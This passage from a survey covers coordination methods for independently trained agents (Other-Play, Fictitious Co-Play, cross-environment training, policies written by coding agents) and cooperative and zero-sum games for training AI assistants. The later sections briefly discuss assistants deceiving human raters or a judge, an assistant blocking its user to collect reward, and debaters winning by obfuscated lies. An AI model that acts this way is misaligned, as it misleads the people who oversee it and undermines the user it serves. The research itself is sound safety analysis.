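which is highest when the player chooses uniformly at random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove that above some value of $\alpha$, idealised gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. This policy also treats symmetric actions alike, without anyone having to list the symmetries.

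In their example, both players receive

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Self-play finds one of the two diagonal cells with a payoff of 2. Agents from runs that found different cells get −2 when paired, so the average over many runs is 0. The third action gives both players 1 whatever the partner does. With $\alpha = 1.2$, just above the threshold for this game, the equations for the limiting policy give the third action a probability of about 0.44 and the others 0.28 each. The average payoff is then only 0.69 because the players still randomise. If each player instead always takes their most likely action, a step Forkel and colleagues call *greedification*, both choose the third action and get 1.

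In their Hanabi experiments, a bonus with $\alpha = 0.05$ almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play. In Overcooked, cross-play scores could keep improving up to $\alpha = 0.5$, whereas earlier work that they cite had used at most 0.1. The method works poorly when the bonus has to be so large that it outweighs the game's rewards. Forkel and colleagues give a small game in which this happens, and they found the same problem in Yokai. In the side-of-the-road game, a large bonus makes both drivers choose a side at random, which is compatible with every partner but still causes a crash half the time.

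### Varied partners and varied tasks

The methods above try to make separately trained agents alike. Another approach is to train one agent to work with partners who differ. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced *Fictitious Co-Play*, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
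2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

Partners trained from different random seeds have different habits, and versions saved at different points in training have different levels of skill. Because these partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. It can do this only if the game lasts long enough to reveal a partner's habits. In the one-round lever game, its expected payoff would remain at 0.11.

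Varying the partners' skill mattered more than varying their network design. Paired with a model of human players in Overcooked, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 without the partners' earlier versions. Varying the network design reversed part of this drop, but had no added benefit when the earlier versions were included.

Competitive training also uses pools of past policies, but it uses them to find the learner's weaknesses rather than to teach it compatible behaviour. Learning to work with all 96 partners in its pool may not help a Fictitious Co-Play agent cooperate with a new partner who uses a convention missing from that pool.

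*Cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), Jha and colleagues' method, keeps a single self-play partner and varies the task instead. Besides the grid game described earlier, they built a generator that can make about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained for 3 billion steps in these kitchens, which excluded the five original ones. When tested in the original five, CEC agents from separate runs did better together than Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had learned to handle different partners but not different layouts, scored 0.

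Extra training in one original kitchen improved CEC's score there but reduced it in new ones. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* presents a method that blocks some states of a single game during training, to add variety without building new kitchens. This exposes the agent to the kinds of behaviour it might meet in weaker partners.

### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had already scored. On the same deals, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, lower 3 times and the same twice. The self-play agent had averaged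 20.99 points in cross-play with partners from runs that differed only in their random seed, but this did not make it a good partner for people.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online to play Overcooked. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries on average than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others. This is good evidence that useful training partners need not imitate people, but the comparison somewhat favored the new method. The researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of this data for the model of people that served as the training partner, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

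The study by Jha and colleagues involved 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. When paired with people, CEC agents that had not trained in these kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had. They scored lower than E3T, another specialist, which adds randomness to its training partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. Yet participants rated the CEC agents more highly as partners and found them the most adaptable and least frustrating. CEC agents also collided with people least often.

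A team's score can therefore be a poor measure of cooperation. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent can score well by making the person adapt to it or by doing the job alone. Simulated tests by Strouse and colleagues suggest that the second possibility matters. Their agent averaged 8.6 deliveries with partners whose networks were untrained and 10.6 with the model of people, so it could produce most of the team's output with a partner who contributed very little. People also moved rarely in the human study.

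Players' ratings of an agent also don't establish whether it cooperates, because an agent that keeps out of the way may be pleasant to play with and still do most of the work independently. In both kitchens that Jha and colleagues used with people, one cook can make and serve a soup alone. Forced Coordination would be a better test of whether the players depend on each other, because neither cook can make and serve a soup alone there. In other kitchens, researchers could compare each team's score with the agent's score when its partner stands still.

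### Policies written by language models

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much higher cross-play scores with *coding agents*, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. The method uses no new learning algorithm. Each agent writes a policy as ordinary code, runs it in simulated self-play, and revises it. During the tests, the finished program plays without the language model.

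Each run lasted up to two hours. The agent was instructed to write a policy that would work with independently generated partners. It received the rules, a template and the means to simulate games, but no internet access, simulator source code or strategy advice. It could measure performance only in self-play, so it had to judge which version would do best with an unfamiliar partner. The researchers ran each model six times per game, with differently worded instructions each time so that the policies couldn't rely on identical prompts.

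Besides the Demo Cook kitchens and the Test Time kitchens, where the cooks have to work out a code as they play, OvercookedV2 has Grounded Coordination kitchens. In these, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it, at a cost of 5 points. These are the average cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
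| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test Time Simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test Time Wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The Test Time results are the most striking, because a fixed code can't produce them unless all the runs happen to arrive at the same code. Chirra and colleagues found programs that signalled a convention, detected when the partner departed from it, and changed their behaviour to establish another. Policies written by different models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best pairing.

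In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, Other-Play had the best earlier cross-play score, 4.8. High-entropy training reached 4.1 and off-belief learning 2.8. GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 7.0. With imperfect memory, Other-Play scored at most 0.3, while the two models' policies scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games of this version, but none of them played with a coding agent's policy.

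### What made the coding agents work

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had earlier language models write a policy in one attempt, and found coordination failures even in simple games. In the newer study, revising the code after simulated games improved cross-play over the first version in all 30 combinations of model and game that the researchers compared. Better models also helped. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten games with a single attempt, while the small model GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 4 points in Test Time Wide even after revision, less than Fictitious Co-Play.

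When Chirra and colleagues instead told the agents to maximise self-play, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore also made the models better at inventing private conventions when that was the goal.

### Hanabi with written conventions

People who play Hanabi often agree on conventions beforehand, which the usual definition of zero-shot coordination doesn't allow. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents a description of the basic "H-group" conventions, a published set of rules for interpreting hints. They then tested the agents' policies with *human-data bots*, which had learned from more than 147,000 games between people, and with a community-written program that follows the H-group conventions. No people took part in these tests.

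| Method | Own partner | Other runs | Human-data bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
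| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's policy | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The convention bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored almost as much with it when the instructions included the written conventions. The same instructions slightly lowered the policies' score with the human-data bots. "Human-like" play evidently differs between the two kinds of bot. The gap is larger for off-belief learning, which scored 19.70 with one kind and 5.19 with the other.

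The generated programs fell clearly short of the learned policies in self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of hints implies. Neural networks can learn this from billions of steps of practice, but self-play gives them no way to follow a written convention. The *hybrid* method combines the two by training a network to minimise

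$$L_{\text{self-play}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{imitation}},$$

where the second term penalises the network for giving a low probability to the action that the generated program would take. With two players, the hybrid nearly matched the best earlier cross-play score and was the best partner for both kinds of bot. With five players, it scored 20.03 with the convention bot, slightly less than the 20.91 of GPT-6 Astra's own code.

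### Whether the models already knew the answers

Language models' training data may include text about these games, so Chirra and colleagues questioned the models about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens and scored zero on questions about how to coordinate in them. Both Claude models in this test named all six, though no model reproduced a layout exactly. In Hanabi, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the H-group conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples.

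The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 and 77 points and ordinary self-play agents averaged 31 and 36. In one of these kitchens, the self-play agents scored higher with their own partners than GPT-6 Astra did, 90 to 74, so greater skill alone doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's advantage with new partners.

These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised solutions, but they don't rule out more general shared knowledge. Separate runs of one model start with identical parameters, and different models have probably learned from much of the same text. They may therefore settle on the same plan, as two people who lose each other in a city may both think of the main station. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this could help, and note that people rely on shared knowledge too.

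The coding agents therefore have an advantage that the designers' original problem ruled out. A language model reads a description that names objects, such as onions, while Other-Play has to coordinate without names. Using those names is sensible for a partner that will work with people, but the results don't show that coding agents could coordinate as well in a game whose objects and actions had no familiar meaning.

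## Cooperative and competitive games in the training of AI assistants

An AI assistant's most important partner is its user, whom it meets only after training. The usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has no second player, because the people involved supply the reward but take no actions in the game. They compare responses, a program learns a reward function that predicts their choices, and the assistant learns to write responses that this function scores highly.

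In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out two drawbacks of training an assistant on human ratings. The assistant can earn reward by fooling the raters, and it has little reason to ask a clarifying question because it is rewarded for a single response, not for how the conversation turns out.

A designer who adds a second player to an assistant's training must choose how to reward the two players. In a common-payoff game, the user and the assistant receive the same reward. This assumes that one reward function describes what the user wants and that the designer can roughly predict how the user will behave. In a zero-sum game, two AI systems compete, which assumes that the rules of the game or a judge will determine the right winner.

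### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a common-payoff Markov game between a human $H$ and a robot or assistant $R$. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It is the tuple

$$(S, A_H, A_R, P, \Theta, R, P_0, \gamma),$$

where $\Theta$ is a set of possible goals and $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. The human sees the goal $\theta$ and the assistant doesn't. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$.

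The assistant's objective is to maximise the human's reward, not to copy the human's desires. For example, an assistant that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

In an example from the paper, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

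Suppose the human acts as if alone and makes whichever pair is worth more. An assistant that expects this will respond to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. But if $\theta = 0.49$, the human can do better by making one of each:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Value of human's items | Value of assistant's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
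| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 to show the assistant that the two products are worth nearly the same. In general, the total reward is 51 after one of each, $92\theta$ after two paperclips and $92(1-\theta)$ after two staples. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The assistant's replies are still best responses, so this is an equilibrium. The human teaches because the assistant's output counts towards the human's reward, even though the reward function has no term for teaching.

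The players have to agree on the code. They would also be in equilibrium if two staples meant "make paperclips", although they would earn up to 2 less.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method, infers a person's reward function by assuming that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this assumption on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned better from a simulated human who chose a path to be informative than from one who only maximised reward. In one case, the reward-maximiser went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

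### Two reductions to one player

An assistance game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP because its only private information is a goal that never changes. The coordinator from the section on hidden information therefore has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states to track, one for each pair of state and goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief about the goal and, for the human, the goal itself.

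This reduction finds the best result the two players could achieve if they agreed on a plan in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan.

A different reduction makes the human part of the environment. If the designer assumes a fixed human policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$, the assistant faces a POMDP on its own. After each human action, it updates its belief $b$ by

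$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta).$$

The solution is a best response to the assumed human, and how well it works with a real one depends on the assumption.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about $10^{400}$, in which a human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly.

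PPO, the standard method from the section on teams, failed here. The reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even sensible guesses about the house were often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that building tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The tree search uses these predictions in place of the actual rewards and the human's future actions, which are unknown.

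In the first tests, the partner was a model that imitated human players, and the houses were new to the assistant:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well without search during the tests, so its advantage came from what the network had learned.

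Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the other wrong ones.

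The study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant to compare against, because raters would have struggled to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The imitation assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, since its training data included only nine games with a human helper.

### Modelling the human and sharing the reward

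The assistant learns about the goal only through its model of the human, so it can get the goal wrong when a real person doesn't behave like the model. Suppose a person for whom $\theta = 0.9$ makes two staples by mistake. An assistant that assumes people never make mistakes will conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 9, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 81. It could not correct this error even in a longer game, because it has assigned the true goal a probability of zero.

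The assistant can allow for the human's mistakes. In the grid experiment, the robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it assumed perfection, many different goals would have led to the same path.

A designer can also fit the human model to data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two that had learned to maximise reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and assistants trained with these two models performed worst. Models based purely on imitation predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation with search and completed 26% of a house in the same time. This fits the Overcooked results, where training with a human model also helped, but the data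 for this comparison came from only five people playing one game.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a learner whose partner may be suboptimal. The learner changes its own policy from one episode to the next and observes how the partner responds. The paper shows that the learner can learn the shared reward efficiently if its policies have a large enough effect on what happens next. The partner still tries to maximise reward, so this weakens the assumption about human behaviour without removing it.

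The other part of the objection is that the assistant and its user may not actually share a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast an assistant with an employee, who has their own desires. They say a machine's goals can differ from its user's only because the designer can't fully specify what the user wants. This is true of the game they define, but in practice a designer has to write a set $\Theta$ that includes what the user wants and train a network that pursues it.

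Small changes to the reward can mean that the assistant and the human no longer share the same payoff. One of the extra training signals for PPO in the table rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the human from building in order to place the blocks itself.

The Minecraft program could calculate the reward because it had the plan of the house. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one language model play a user with a written task, while another reads the task and judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then earn no reward for deceiving the simulated user, but it could still gain by deceiving the judge.

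### Debate as a zero-sum game

A judge may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct but still be able to follow an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI systems to argue before a human judge:

1. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making statements.
3. The judge decides who won, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

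After training, the user only needs the answers from the first step.

The rewards are opposed so that each system gains by exposing the other's errors. If both were rewarded whenever the judge accepted an answer, a system that noticed its partner's error would do best not to point it out.

In a simplified version of the proposal, player 1 gives an answer and player 2 always objects. The judge upholds the objection with probability $p$ if the answer is wrong and $f$ if it is right. Player 1 therefore wins with probability $1-f$ by telling the truth and $1-p$ by lying. If $p = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, a true answer wins 70% of the time and a lie wins 20%. The judge can make many mistakes, but the proposal relies on real errors being easier to prove than invented ones, so that $p > f$.

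Irving and colleagues state this assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they expect that in every equilibrium both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that their 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and doesn't analyse it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later defined the game more precisely. Player 1's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and player 2's is the probability that the judge doesn't. With a suitable protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that needs only limited computation and guarantees it a high payoff against any opponent.

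All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but they can lead to different answers. If $p = f$ in the simplified version, lying and telling the truth are both equilibrium policies. This could happen if a false argument were so complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge could locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore counts a protocol as successful only if *every* equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Training also has to get close to an equilibrium, which self-play in Go did not reliably do.

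*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related form of debate on mathematics and science questions. Copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, argued for and against an answer before a judge. This system averaged 72.5% over seven benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for a system in which the copies cooperated. The two systems also differ in other ways, and the model had not been trained to win debates, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of debate training.

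In one of their examples, a model that had to argue against an answer of 4 reasoned that it should find a different answer and convince the judge of it. This shows a risk of assigning a system to the opposing side, since the system then has a reason to disagree even when the answer is correct. Irving and colleagues avoid this by letting both systems give the same answer.

### Self-play on games to improve reasoning

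Games with fixed rules can be scored without a judge. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and general reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before each move and receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so SPIRAL keeps a separate average result for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its benchmark scores fell.

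With the correction, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the training games contained a benchmark problem. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. The gains were much smaller for models with more previous training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained on reasoning problems rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

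A model can win by learning tricks that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore have GPT-4 score the model's reasoning. If $A$ is SPIRAL's corrected reward, their method trains on

$$A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi,$$

where $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, measures how general the reasoning is, and $\psi$, between −1 and 1, measures whether it develops over the game. The two players' training signals no longer have to be opposed, since both can earn a positive $\psi$.

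In lost games, the formula oddly discourages good reasoning more strongly than bad reasoning. If $A = -1$, the best possible reasoning gets −0.8 and the worst gets −0.2. Wins make up for this, because the best reasoning then gets 1.2 and the worst still gets −0.2.

Stratagem scored higher than both the original model and SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it raised the original model's score from 10% to 20%, or from three to six correct answers out of 30. But its advantage over SPIRAL depends on Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL, which scored 45% on the AMC 2023 competition, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 61.6%. On the eight benchmarks that the two papers share, Stratagem averages 43.3%, slightly below SPIRAL's published 44.5%.

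### Whether opposition causes the gain

Liu and colleagues attribute SPIRAL's results to an opponent that improves along with the learner. In their experiments, training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed language model helped at first but then levelled off. By the end, the learner was beating the fixed model in 62.5% of games, while in self-play it won about half its games against a recent version of itself. These results are good evidence that an adapting opponent helps, but every game in the comparison was zero-sum, so they don't show whether the rewards need to be opposed.

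Yuan and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they used one training method for two zero-sum games and for a small version of Hanabi, where the players share a reward. The table shows average scores on the seven benchmarks:

| Training game | Model alone | In debate | In the cooperative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
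| Three-card poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

When the model worked alone, Hanabi helped more than poker and less than noughts and crosses, so opposed rewards are apparently not necessary for a gain. In debate, the two zero-sum games helped more than Hanabi. All these differences are small, and one extra correct answer on the 30-question AIME test raises the average by about half a point. The games also differ in much more than their reward rule, so a cleaner experiment would keep one game and change only who gets the points, as in the two versions of grid football in the first section.

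Much of the benefit may not require reinforcement learning on games at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games. They first trained smaller models to imitate a larger model's reasoning as it played against itself, and then continued with self-play. For comparison, they trained the same models on the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. These are average scores on 13 benchmarks:

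| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the first Qwen model, imitating solutions to ordinary problems worked as well as imitating play in SPIRAL's three games, and for the Mistral model it worked much better than imitating play in either set of games. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, far less than imitation had added for most of the models. When Li and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the game examples, leaving only the moves, the first Qwen model's score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score.
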